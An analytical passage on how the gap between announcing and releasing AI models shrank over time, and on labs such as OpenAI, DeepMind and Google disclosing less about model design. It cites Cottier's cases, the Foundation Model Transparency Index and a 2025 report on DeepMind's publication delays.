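The clearest change in the table is the shorter gap between announcement and use. OpenAI announced the full GPT-2 almost nine months before anyone could download it, and Google showed LaMDA fifteen months before the public could try it. Nobody outside the labs ever used Meena, DALL-E or Gopher. By contrast, people could use Codex, Jurassic-1, Claude, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement. The exception among the later models is o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and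 released the following April.

How long a lab waited depended more on its business than on the year. A research lab gets credit for a result whether or not anybody can use the system, while a company selling a service wants people to be able to buy what it announces. In 2021, AI21 opened its model to customers immediately, while DeepMind had a better model that it had not released.

The table does not show that selling models made labs release them sooner. Showing this would require completion and first-use dates for many models, and only GPT-3, Claude and GPT-4 have both. OpenAI held GPT-3 for about eight months, when it had no customers for language models, and GPT-4 for about seven, when it had thousands of customers and its partner Microsoft was impatient to use the model. One of those figures is a guess, and two models are too few to establish a trend, but they do not support the idea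 that revenue had already ended OpenAI's willingness to wait. The table's models from 2025 and 2026 cannot be compared because their completion dates are unknown.

Labs' disclosures changed more. In all nine of Cottier's cases, the developers published the model's design and the main settings they had used to train it, even when they withheld the weights. Rethink Priorities estimated that knowing the settings saves an imitator about 8% of the computing cost. OpenAI left all of this, including the model's size, out of its March 2023 GPT-4 report and gave both competition and safety as reasons.

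Cottier predicted in 2022, with 70% confidence, that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which is consistent with that prediction. The 2025 index had new questions and new companies, which may explain part of the fall. The index began in 2023, so it doesn't measure how open labs were before they had models to sell.

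An April 2025 press report excerpted on Slashdot said that DeepMind now had a rule of holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release. One researcher there could not imagine the lab publishing the Transformer paper today. DeepMind had kept Gopher to itself for twice that long in 2021, when no such rule is known to have existed. The report linked the new policy to Google's drive to make money from AI, whereas the only reason on record for withholding Gopher's weights is the harm they might do.
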